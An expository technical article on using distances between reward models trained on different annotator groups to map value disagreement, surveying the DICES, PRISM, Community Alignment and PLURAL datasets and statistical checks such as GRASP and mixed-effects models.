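# Using distances between reward models to map value disagreement among annotator groups

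## What the method measures and what it needs

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Developers of AI chatbots train it on the judgements of annotators, people who compare or rate answers, until it can predict which answers they prefer. They then use its scores to train the chatbot. Annotators sometimes disagree, and some of their disagreements follow country, religion or politics. One way to measure such disagreements is to train a separate reward model on each group's judgements and see how differently the models score the same answers. This gives a distance for each pair of groups, and together the distances form a rough map of where the groups' values differ.

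*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of how two groups of users might want different things. A user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One answer offers comfort in the language of faith, and the other says in secular terms that healing takes time. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 80% of a religious group prefer the spiritual answer and only 20% of a secular group do. If the two groups are pooled in equal numbers, the judgements split 50–50, which looks like indifference. If there are three secular annotators for every religious one, support for the spiritual answer drops to 35%. A developer who sees only the pooled judgements would conclude that people mildly prefer the secular answer, and couldn't tell that one group strongly preferred the spiritual one.

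Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the same pair of percentages to show that a model can be wrong about both groups and still exactly match their pooled preferences. This happens when the groups are equal in size and the model attributes each group's preferences to the other.

### From preference pairs to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one the annotator preferred. Nobody writes down how good an answer is in absolute terms, so the training has to work back from choices to scores. The usual way is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores produce choices. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ on prompt $x$ is

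$$P_x(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r$ is the score. A gap of 0 between the two scores means a 50% chance. A gap of 1 means $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Going the other way, the religious group's 80% corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ in favour of the spiritual answer.

The reward model starts as a base model, a pretrained language model, with its output changed to a single number. Fine-tuning then adjusts its weights to make the following loss as small as possible, where $y^+$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y^-$ the one they rejected:

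$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\right)}\Big).$$

A pair adds about 0.31 to the loss if the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher. Training fits a single set of weights to thousands of prompts at once, and the resulting network can score any text, including text no annotator saw.

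The formula uses only the gaps between scores on the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score on a prompt changes no prediction, so two reward models can predict exactly the same preferences and still give quite different scores. A sensible reward distance has to ignore such differences. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes one candidate, the EPIC distance, which ignores differences that cannot change the best behaviour.

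Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a free choice of score for every answer, a pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose we add a third, bland answer to the example ("I'm so sorry, do you want to talk about it?"), and each group picks it over its own favourite 40% of the time and over the other group's favourite 95% of the time. In an equal pool, the bland answer wins 67.5% of its comparisons and the other two win about 41% each. The pooled reward model therefore ranks the bland answer first, although neither group would. This may be a decent compromise for a chatbot that must give everybody the same reply, but the ranking doesn't show what each group wants.

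### How the score steers a chatbot

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model's probabilities toward answers with high scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the reference model, the language model as it stood before this stage. Formally, training looks for the policy $\pi$ (a rule that assigns probabilities to answers) that maximises

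$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where KL measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes. In the idealised case the solution is $\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$.

In the lopsided pool, 65% of judgements favoured the secular answer, which gives a pooled score gap of $\ln(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$. If the reference model was equally likely to write either answer, the trained model writes the secular one 65% of the time at $\beta = 1$, matching the pool, and 96% of the time at $\beta = 5$. A disagreement that pooling has already blurred can therefore almost disappear from the finished chatbot's answers. Halpern and colleagues make the more general point that hard optimisation can magnify errors that looked minor in the reward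 model.

### The proposal, and what it adds to a survey

The proposed method trains a separate group reward model on each annotator group's judgements instead of pooling them, using the same base model and settings each time. All the models then score one evaluation set of prompts and answers, and these scores give a reward distance for each pair of models. Seven groups give 21 distances. A plot can then show each group as a point, with similar models close together. Adding the pooled reward model to the plot shows which groups it is closest to.

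Social scientists already make maps of this sort from surveys. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) builds a preference dataset from the Integrated Values Survey, which holds the answers of 156,658 people in 92 countries. The paper reports that a simple classifier using those answers could identify which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. That signal is strong, but it comes from careful, nationally representative sampling that few annotator pools come close to matching.

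A reward model, unlike a survey, can score new texts. Knowing how important God is to a respondent is not enough to tell which of two replies to a bereaved user they would prefer, and a survey contains no ratings of those replies. A group's reward model can score both, along with chatbot answers written after it was trained.

Some evidence suggests that maps of values drawn from surveys do not automatically apply to chatbot answers. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday prompts. Most of the answer sets varied along two dimensions that explain much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey (traditional against secular-rational values, and survival against self-expression). On the chatbot prompts, these dimensions explained little of the difference between countries, while people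 within each country differed widely. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. The finding is a reason to measure preferences over answers directly. It also suggests that, on prompts like these, a map that plots countries as points might show little distance between them.

### What it assumes

Extending the method to new texts is useful only if the model has learned the group's values, and accuracy figures are modest. In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model trained on PRISM, a public dataset of conversations rated by 1,500 people, correctly predicted 64% of the choices of participants it had not seen in training, where chance would give 50%. That leaves a lot unexplained, although part of the shortfall is unavoidable because a pooled model must be wrong about someone whenever two people disagree, and people are not fully consistent in their own choices.

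A reward model may also learn preferences that have nothing to do with values. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for individual countries with a method that gives extra weight to certain preference pairs. In the examples of those pairs that they looked at, the choice often depended on tone, style or depth of explanation. A reward distance does not distinguish a difference in taste for longer answers from a disagreement about religion. The data can also hide a real difference. Zhang and colleagues point out that if both answers in every pair are secular, no annotator can reveal a preference for a spiritual one.

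The method also assumes that the groups are meaningful units. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so when a group splits evenly over a pair of answers, the two scores are nearly equal, just as they would be if nobody in the group had a preference. Researchers can lose the range of opinion even earlier, when they build the training data. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) builds each group's preference pairs by marking the most popular option as preferred and all the others as rejected, including options a large minority chose, so the resulting model reflects only the group's plurality view.

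Demographics may also be the wrong way to divide annotators. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, clustered raters by values inferred from their past judgements and found these clusters far more predictive than demographic groupings of the same size. Wu and Bodhwani accept demographic labels for defining and auditing a population, but not as a sign that the group has one canonical viewpoint. It seems right to read a group reward model the same way, as a summary of what one pool of annotators chose on the pairs they saw.

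### Three senses of pluralistic alignment

Research on building AI systems around human disagreement is called pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) separates three aims within it. Sorensen's dissertation illustrates all three with the question of whether governments may moderate public social media content.

Under **Overton pluralism**, the model presents every reasonable view in one answer. On moderation, for example, the answer would cover the many people who oppose it as a threat to free speech, others who accept it to prevent terrorism, and a few who want it used against misinformation. Somebody has to decide which views count as reasonable, and a poor choice produces false balance.

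A **steerable** model answers from one requested perspective, for example that of a person who puts free speech first. It risks stereotyping, especially when the perspective is broad, such as a nationality.

**Distributional pluralism** means that the model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. In Sorensen's illustration, it would say yes for public safety reasons 45% of the time, no for free speech reasons 32%, and yes because of misinformation 9%. Such a model needs a population to copy, and it reproduces that population's common harmful opinions in proportion. Wu and Bodhwani treat whose preferences set the standard as a separate question, which anyone who claims pluralism has to answer, whichever of the three aims they pursue.

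Group reward models fit the steerable aim most directly, because each one scores how well an answer suits one group. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using reward models tuned to a particular attribute to test whether steering has worked. For the distributional aim, a developer would also need to know each group's share of the population and the spread of opinion within each group. A map of distances does not help a developer decide which answers are reasonable.

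### The steps, and how many of them anyone has taken

The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose the groups and the preference data. The best data are replicated ratings, in which annotators from every group judge the same items; DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, has many annotators per conversation.
2. Test the raw judgements for disagreement between the groups before training anything.
3. Train one group reward model per group.
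4. Choose an evaluation set and a reward distance, and compute the distance for every pair of models.
5. Estimate the noise floor, the distance to expect between two models whose annotators do not differ in their values.
6. Draw the map and check that it holds up.

Each component is in print. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have put them all together.

Oh and colleagues come closest to this method. They trained a reward model for each of seven countries (Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada) on PRISM data. Their goal was better prediction, so they tested each model on its own country's preferences and did not map the distances between countries. Ordinary fine-tuning on a country's data raised average accuracy from 58.6% to 62.1% for the smaller of their two reward models, but only from 62.6% to 62.9% for the larger. The larger model's flat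 accuracy doesn't prove that its country versions were alike, but it is a reason to establish a noise floor before interpreting the distances between them.

Other studies compare language models instead of reward models. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) reports that models tuned on feedback from liberal and White annotators scored slightly higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on feedback from conservative and Black annotators, respectively, consistently across seven model architectures. Agarwal and colleagues tuned a separate language model for each of five countries on synthetic preferences derived from the values survey, and compared each model with a cultural profile of its country.

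Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, compared groups most directly. They tuned two copies of the same language model on synthetic feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, the other from the reverse. On 160 unseen questions that divide the parties, the copies chose different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family, and in every run the difference was in the expected political direction. The main experiment had no control pair of copies tuned separately on feedback from the same mix of people, so some of this disagreement may be training noise. A side experiment with a smaller model, run once per condition, gives a hint of how much. Its copies differed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience and on 3.8% when both learned from the whole population.

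## Choosing annotator groups and preference data

Two group reward models can differ because the groups want different things or because they judged different material. The easiest way to rule out the second explanation is to choose the data carefully. Ideally, people from every group would choose between the same answers, those answers would express different values, and each group would have enough members to train a model. DICES, PRISM and Community Alignment are the public datasets that come closest, but none fully meets all three conditions.

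### Shared items and self-chosen prompts

DICES has the cleanest design. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had raters judge a chatbot's last reply in a sample drawn from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke it into an unsafe reply. For the smaller of their two collections, DICES-350, they planned to recruit 120 raters in the United States, ten for each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White). They recruited 123, who each rated all 350 conversations, and then dropped 19 for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 are unevenly split by age, with 49 in Generation Z and only 27 in Generation X or older.

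Because every rater rated every conversation, a difference between two groups' ratings can't come from one group having seen worse conversations. Each group also has a decent number of raters per item. The smallest of the four planned ethnic groups kept 21 raters, so the share of that group who call a given reply unsafe has a standard error of at most $\sqrt{0.25/21}$, or 11 percentage points. The larger collection, DICES-990, adds a comparison between the United States and India, with 173 raters across the two countries and 60 to 70 ratings per conversation, but each rater saw only some of the conversations.

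DICES contains no preference pairs. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about a single reply (24 in DICES-990), covering matters such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. Aroyo and colleagues count a rating as unsafe if it includes at least one "yes". To train a reward model on such data, a researcher could drop the comparison and treat the score as the log-odds that a member of group $g$ finds the reply safe:

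$$P_g(\text{safe} \mid x, y) = \sigma\big(r_g(x,y)\big).$$

If 80% of one group and 60% of another call a reply safe, the two models should score it at about 1.39 and 0.41. If one group is stricter about everything, its model will give every reply a lower score. A reward distance designed for preference pairs ignores a constant shift like this, even though the shift here is a real disagreement.

Another option is to build artificial pairs by matching a reply that most of a group called safe with one that most of it called unsafe. Because the two replies come from different conversations, the model may learn to recognize dangerous-sounding topics instead of unsafe replies. With either option, 350 conversations are very few for training a model to score new texts. Safety ratings also differ from preferences, since a chatbot that refuses every request is safe but not useful. DICES is better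 suited to testing whether groups disagree at all, or to checking models trained on other data.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and living in 38. Of these, 1,396 held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Up to four models answered a participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn. Any two answers to the same prompt form a preference pair if their scores differ, and the gap between the scores roughly indicates how strong the preference was.

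The difficulty is that participants wrote their own prompts, so people from different groups mostly judged different texts. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations on anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. The topics also differed somewhat between groups. Women and non-binary participants brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

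Two groups that would make the same choices on the same prompts can still end up far apart on the map if their prompts cover different topics. Suppose that everyone in both groups picks the cautious answer over the blunt one 75% of the time on political questions and 25% of the time on everyday ones. Group A asks about politics in 80% of its prompts and group B in 20%. The cautious answer then wins $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 65\%$ of group A's comparisons and only 35% of group B's. A reward model that learns only a general preference about caution would score cautious answers 0.62 higher than blunt ones for group A and 0.62 lower for group B, so the map would show the groups as having opposite tastes.

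A better reward model would learn that the preference depends on the topic. But group A's model was trained on few everyday prompts and group B's on few political ones, so each has to extrapolate to the other group's topics. Letting groups choose their own prompts can also hide a real disagreement if neither group raises the subject that divides them.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this problem with an example in which men ask more about aliens, a topic GPT-4 handles poorly, and so appear to dislike GPT-4. But when they grouped nearly identical prompts, 84% of the groupings contained a mix of people at least as diverse as random sampling would produce. One grouping, around the question "Does God exist?", had seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People's preferences still differed within such groupings. A researcher could therefore match groups by topic before training,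 but would have to discard much of the data.

Of the three datasets, only Community Alignment combines the two designs, offering real choices between answers along with replicated ratings. Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 choices from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each choice, the annotator picked the best of four answers. Annotators began with ready-made prompts and later wrote their own. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

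The overlap is of limited use for three reasons. First, it seems to lie mostly within languages. The team wrote 1,146 prompts in English and had them translated, so a count of 2,582 must treat translations as separate prompts. According to the paper, people translated the prompts, but a language model generated the answers. French and Brazilian annotators therefore probably judged different answers, while left-wing and right-wing Americans could judge the same ones.

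Second, splitting ten people into groups leaves few in each. About 17% of the American annotators lean right and 33% lean left, so a typical set of ten Americans has about two who lean right and three who lean left. That is far too few to say how either group feels about a single prompt, although differences can still emerge across hundreds of prompts.

The third reason is the choice of subjects. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model draft the ready-made prompts, they told it to avoid politics, health, hate speech, misinformation and civil rights, among other things. The prompts that many people share are therefore mostly about writing, travel, productivity and similar subjects. Annotators could raise their values in the prompts they wrote themselves, but those prompts have the same problem as PRISM's.

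### Answers that differ enough to choose between

Even with shared prompts, annotators' value disagreements can only show up if the answers differ on those values. Zhang and colleagues compared the preferences of their 15,000 survey participants with the answers that 21 language models gave to the same everyday prompts, scoring both on the two World Values Survey dimensions. Nearly all the models' English answers were secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people's preference scores fell within the range that the models covered.

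Preference data is usually collected by sampling several answers independently and asking people to choose among them. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from one model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and one that stressed economic and physical security (survival values) 30% of the time. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help, because it changed the wording more than the values. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

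Zhang and colleagues then tested whether such answers are good enough to learn from. They took the PRISM prompts and replaced the human ratings with the choices of an AI judge that always favoured one value, for example by picking the more traditional answer. This judge stood in for an annotator with fixed tastes. When the candidate answers were too similar to tell apart, it picked one at random, which made the training data noisy. They tuned a chatbot on these choices and had the same judge compare its answers with the original chatbot's, so a win rate of 50% would mean that the chatbot had learned nothing.

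An 8-billion-parameter chatbot tuned toward traditional values won 56% of the time with PRISM's own answers, which came from 21 models, and 81% with answers written to differ from one another. For survival values, the figures were 62% and 81%. The experiment tuned chatbots, not reward models, and covered only two dimensions of value, but it suggests that group reward models trained on PRISM could look alike only because the answers were too similar to reveal the groups' differences.

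As an easy remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", instead of sampling answers one at a time. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely. Of the sets produced this way, 60% included a traditional answer and 53% included a survival answer. Community Alignment uses the technique throughout, with one ordinary answer added in the first turn of each conversation.

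The technique has two drawbacks for measuring distances between groups, which always depend on the answers that people compare. All of Community Alignment's answers come from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, so they include only the values that this model produces when prompted for diversity. People will also probably disagree more often over answers designed to clash than over the answers a chatbot normally gives.

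PLURAL, the dataset derived from the Integrated Values Survey, avoids the shortage of variety by using a language model to generate both answers in every pair. Agarwal and colleagues selected 100 people from each of 20 countries. For each person and each of 41 groups of survey questions, the model wrote a prompt, an answer the person would presumably like and one they would presumably dislike. Nobody chose between these answers. The model was given each person's demographic profile and survey responses, so some of the difference between countries may come from stereotypes in the model. Agarwal and colleagues checked the data by hand for this, but a reward distance computed from PLURAL would still measure differences between preferences that a language model inferred from survey responses.

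### Which attribute defines a group

Country is the obvious way to group annotators and is easy to record, but countries differ in more than values. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, participants chose between three answers written to express particular values and one ordinary answer from Llama. Americans chose the ordinary answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%. That gap might reflect values, but it might also reflect the translation or how used people are to a chatbot's style. People within each country also disagreed widely in that survey, so country may not be the most revealing division.

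Ethnicity works for grouping annotators only within one country, because the categories mean different things elsewhere. Community Alignment uses racial categories in the United States and Brazil, immigrant status in France, citizenship in Italy, and a distinction between Indo-Aryan and Dravidian in India. PRISM let people describe themselves, which produced 264 descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion. Kirk and colleagues sorted these into broader groups, and generally counted people who identify with a religion but don't believe in it as members. That decision could matter a good deal for a map of religious values.

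Grouping annotators by political leaning has an advantage: left and right within one country share a language and, in Community Alignment, can also share prompts and answers. However, many annotators don't report a leaning. Among the American annotators, 18% said they don't think of themselves in those terms and another 8% preferred not to say. In Italy, about half the annotators gave one of these two answers.

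Some attributes may not divide people at all. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes about 23,000 judgements on what to do in everyday scenarios, with ten annotators per scenario, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom. Annotators chose the action that showed a given trait at about the same rate in every demographic group recorded. The groups may still have disagreed on individual scenarios, since opposite differences can cancel out in an average. Even so, it is unwise to assume that any available label will produce a meaningful map. Aroyo and colleagues likewise report that some demographic attributes influence safety judgements more than others.

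Researchers should choose the attribute that defines the groups before computing any distances. Kirk and colleagues point out that there are endless ways to divide their participants, and that another division might have led to very different results. Someone who tries ten attributes and publishes the map with the largest distances will often be reporting differences that arose by chance.

It also helps to match the groups on everything else. If right-leaning annotators are older on average, the distance between the left and right reward models may partly reflect age. Community Alignment includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but the balancing was meant to make each country's sample resemble its generative AI users in age and gender, and its whole population in ethnicity. It doesn't match a country's left-leaning annotators with its right-leaning ones, so researchers would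 have to do that themselves.

### How many people and pairs remain

Dividing a large dataset by group can leave little data for some groups. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) obtained 57,900 preference pairs from PRISM, or about 41 for each person who held conversations. PRISM's participants include 487 Christians but only 42 Jews, 31 Muslims, 12 Buddhists and 5 Hindus. At that average, the Muslim participants would supply around 1,300 pairs in total.

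Even that figure flatters the data, because 41 choices by one person are not as informative as single choices by 41 people. Survey statisticians correct for this with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judgements, $m$ the number per person and $\rho$ the correlation between judgements by the same person. If $\rho$ were just 0.05, the 1,300 pairs would carry about as much information about Muslims in general as 430 independent ones. Collecting more judgements from the same 31 people would improve the picture of those people much more than the picture of the group.

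Community Alignment has more pairs per person. Picking one answer out of four yields three pairs, since the chosen answer is preferred to each of the others. Verhoeven and colleagues got 137,000 pairs this way from about 770 people in the balanced, English-language part of the data. The three pairs from each choice are not independent either, because they come from a single decision.

In the full American sample, about 113 people lean right and 220 lean left. At the median of 67 choices per annotator, the smaller group would provide about 7,600 choices, or 23,000 pairs, which looks workable. Intersections of groups look too small. The sample has about 80 Black annotators, and if politics were unrelated to ethnicity, 13 of them would lean right. The DICES design included intersections of age and ethnicity from the start, but allowed only ten people for each.

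No source gives a minimum number of annotators for a group reward model, but PRISM offers a rough guide. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random and ranked the 21 language models by that sample's preferences. The order of the top ten shifted a great deal from draw to draw. Ranking language models is a different task from training a reward model, but if samples of 100 people don't produce a stable ranking, a reward model trained on the preferences of 31 people deserves little trust.

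A model trained on several groups together also tends to fit the small ones poorly. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari et al., 2026) tuned a language model on everyone's pooled preferences and then measured how strongly it favoured the answers each education group chose. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, the fit tended to be weakest for the groups with the fewest comparisons, and the overall average hid this. Training a separate model for each group removes the competition between groups, but the small group still has less data. Cutting every group down to the same number of people and comparisons at least prevents a difference in sample size from being mistaken for a difference in values.

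Some annotators also have to be held out for testing. Verhoeven and colleagues split their data by annotator, so that nobody's choices appear in both the training and test sets. Otherwise a reward model could score well by learning the habits of particular annotators. For a group of 31, holding out a fifth means testing on six people.

### Who is missing

All three datasets rely on people who do paid work online, and two of them required participants to know English. PRISM recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website for research participants, and 99% of its text is in English. Its participants are 65% White. Its regional labels can also be misleading. In the "Middle East" group, 94% of participants are from Israel, so a distance between "the Middle East" and "Europe" computed from PRISM would not reflect values in most of the Middle East.

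Community Alignment covers four languages besides English, but its annotators still needed some English to read the instructions and explain their choices. Zhang and colleagues describe their recruitment problems in unusual detail. People over 55 struggled with the software and sometimes needed help by video call. In India, 69% of annotators were men. Education was the hardest to balance, and only 8% of the American annotators had no education beyond secondary school. A second round of recruitment brought in more such people, but Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models treated them differently, apparently because of how they were recruited.

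Reweighting can make a small group count for more, but it can't supply the views of people who never took part. Those missing views also matter when feedback is used to choose a chatbot, since Kirk and colleagues found that choosing one on a single group's feedback tends to leave other people less satisfied. Leaving people out probably also makes groups look more alike than they are, because an English-speaking, university-educated online worker in Brazil may have more in common with a counterpart in France than with most Brazilians.

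Left-leaning and right-leaning Americans in Community Alignment look like the best groups for a first attempt at the whole method. They share a language, each has over 100 members, and they can be compared on identical prompts and answers. The main worry is that the shared prompts avoid politics, so a small distance would not show that the groups agree on political questions. PRISM could supply those questions, with the groups matched by topic.

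| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 123 (104 after quality checks) | 173 (160 after quality checks) | 1,500 (1,396 with conversations) | 3,603 | 2,000 |
| Countries | United States | United States, India | 38 countries of residence | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 20 |
| What people judged | Safety of one reply | Safety of one reply | Two to four answers, each scored 1–100 | Best of four answers | Survey questions only |
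| Source of prompts | People provoking a chatbot | People provoking a chatbot | Each participant | Research team, then each annotator | Language model |
| Same items across groups | Yes, all of them | In part | Rarely | On some prompts, mostly within a language | No |
| Variety of values in the answers | One reply, no alternatives | One reply, no alternatives | Low | High by design | High by design |
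| Most promising groups | Ethnicity, age | Country | United States and United Kingdom; large religious groups | Politics within one country | Country |
| Main drawback | Too few conversations for training | No preference pairs | Topics differ between groups | Shared prompts avoid politics | No real choices between answers |

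## Testing whether the groups disagree before training

Reward models trained on different groups will differ somewhat even if the groups hold the same values, because no two sets of annotators make identical choices. So before training, a researcher should check whether two people from the same group agree more often in the raw ratings than two people from different groups. If they don't, the distance between the groups' reward models doesn't represent a disagreement between the groups.

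Suppose that 80% of group A and 40% of group B call a chatbot's reply unsafe. Two random members of group A then give the same label with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$, and two members of group B with probability $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 52\%$. A member of A and a member of B agree with probability $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 44\%$. Agreement inside the groups averages 60%, which is 16 points higher than agreement across them. More generally, if shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the two groups call a reply unsafe,

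$$\text{average agreement inside} - \text{agreement across} = (p_A - p_B)^2.$$

Because the difference between groups is squared, even a sizeable disagreement barely affects agreement. Two groups that are 10 points apart on every reply have an agreement gap of only 1 point.

### GRASP, step by step

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turn this comparison into a statistical test. For each group, the procedure is as follows.

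1. Measure agreement inside the group. The main measure is Krippendorff's alpha, $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is how often two raters disagree and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree if they labelled at random. If a third of all labels are "unsafe", random labels would clash 44% of the time, so an alpha of 0.2 means that two raters actually disagree about 36% of the time.
2. Measure agreement between the group's members and everyone else. This uses a version of the same measure that only compares pairs of raters from opposite sides.
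3. Divide the first number by the second. The ratio is about 1 if membership makes no difference, and higher if members agree with each other more than with outsiders.
4. Shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, leave each person's ratings as they are, and compute the numbers again. After many shuffles, count how often a random group gets a result as extreme as the real one.

The last step is a permutation test that shuffles annotators between groups, keeping each person's ratings together. Ordinary significance tests assume that ratings are independent, which is false when one person contributes hundreds of them.

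Prabhakaran and colleagues applied GRASP to the 104 reliable raters of DICES-350 and to the D3 dataset. In D3, 4,309 people from eight world regions judged how offensive English social media comments were, with about 24 ratings per comment. Because testing many groups produces false alarms, they report results with and without correcting for them.

| Dataset | Group | Agreement inside | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio | Does the ratio stand out from shuffled groups? |
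|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Men | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 | No |
| DICES-350 | Women | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 | No |
| DICES-350 | Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 | Only before correction |
| DICES-350 | White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | Yes |
| DICES-350 | Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | Only before correction |
| D3 | North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 | Yes |
| D3 | Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 | Yes |
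| D3 | Sinosphere (China and its cultural neighbours) | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 | No |
| D3 | Sinosphere, over 50 | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.23 | Yes |

The evidence for group differences is much weaker in DICES-350 than in D3. In DICES-350, neither age nor gender matters by itself, and some of the other results are probably chance. The test counts only shuffles that are more extreme than the real value in the same direction, so a threshold of 0.05 flags about 10% of comparisons even when groups don't matter. With three comparisons for each of 20 groups, we would expect about six false positives. The test finds 17 significant results before correction and two after it. In D3, six of the eight regions have a ratio significantly above 1 before correction, and three still do afterwards. But many D3 raters were probably reading in a second language, so some of the regional differences may come from differences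 in comprehension.

A high ratio does not by itself show that a group has different values. Latine raters agreed more than random groups did, both with each other and with outsiders, so they may simply have been more consistent. Psychologists correct for consistency by dividing the agreement between two groups by the geometric mean of the agreement within each. For men and women in DICES-350, this gives $0.175/\sqrt{0.187 \times 0.160} \approx 1.01$, which means the two sexes agree with each other about as well as their own consistency allows.

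A group is ideal for a map of values when its members agree with each other and disagree with outsiders. Sinosphere raters over 50 are the closest to this. They agree with everyone else far less than random groups do, and their ratio of internal to outside agreement is the highest in the data. The ratio for the Sinosphere as a whole is 1.00, so a map drawn by region alone would miss this group.

A ratio well below 1 suggests that a group's label covers people with conflicting views. In DICES-350, for example, Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with each other, so a reward model trained on their pooled judgements might represent few of them. Carelessness could also lower agreement inside a group, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that demographics barely predict which annotators are inconsistent in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms.

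Which group appears most cohesive also depends on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine raters were the most cohesive ethnic group in DICES-350 when measured by alpha, but White raters were when measured by the average share of raters who chose the most popular label. One likely reason is that alpha discounts agreement that arises only because most people say "safe" most of the time. Agreement on this kind of task is also low in absolute terms. It was 0.33 to 0.44 within groups in the study that tuned models on liberal and conservative feedback.

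### Splitting the variance among items, people and groups

GRASP can detect that group membership matters, but doesn't show how much it matters compared with the reply and the individual. Multilevel models, also called mixed-effects models, estimate this by splitting the variance of the ratings among its sources. Suppose four people score two replies to the same prompt from 0 to 100:

| Annotator | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
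|---|---|---|
| Ana (group A) | 100 | 50 |
| Alex (group A) | 60 | 10 |
| Bea (group B) | 80 | 50 |
| Ben (group B) | 40 | 10 |

The eight scores average 50 and have a variance of 850, which comes from four sources:

- **Replies.** Reply 1 averages 70 and reply 2 averages 30. Each is 20 points from the overall average, which contributes $20^2 = 400$.
- **Individuals.** In each group, one person scores 20 points above the group's average and the other 20 points below, which contributes another 400.
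- **Groups.** Group A averages 55 and group B 45, which contributes $5^2 = 25$.
- **Interaction between group and reply.** The groups are 20 points apart on reply 1 (80 against 60) but give reply 2 the same average score of 30. This contributes the last 25.

Group membership therefore accounts for 50 of the total variance of 850, or about 6%, even though the groups are 20 points apart on reply 1. Group A prefers reply 1 by 50 points and group B by 30, and this difference comes only from the interaction between group and reply. A reward model trained on preference pairs can't learn that one group scores everything higher, so the interaction is the part of the group variance to check before training one.

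With real data, the model also has to allow for noise. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed the DICES conversations with models of the form

$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \alpha + a_i + c_j + \beta X_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ is rater $i$'s general tendency to call things unsafe, $c_j$ is how unsafe conversation $j$ seems to raters in general, $X_i$ is the rater's demographic profile and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remainder.

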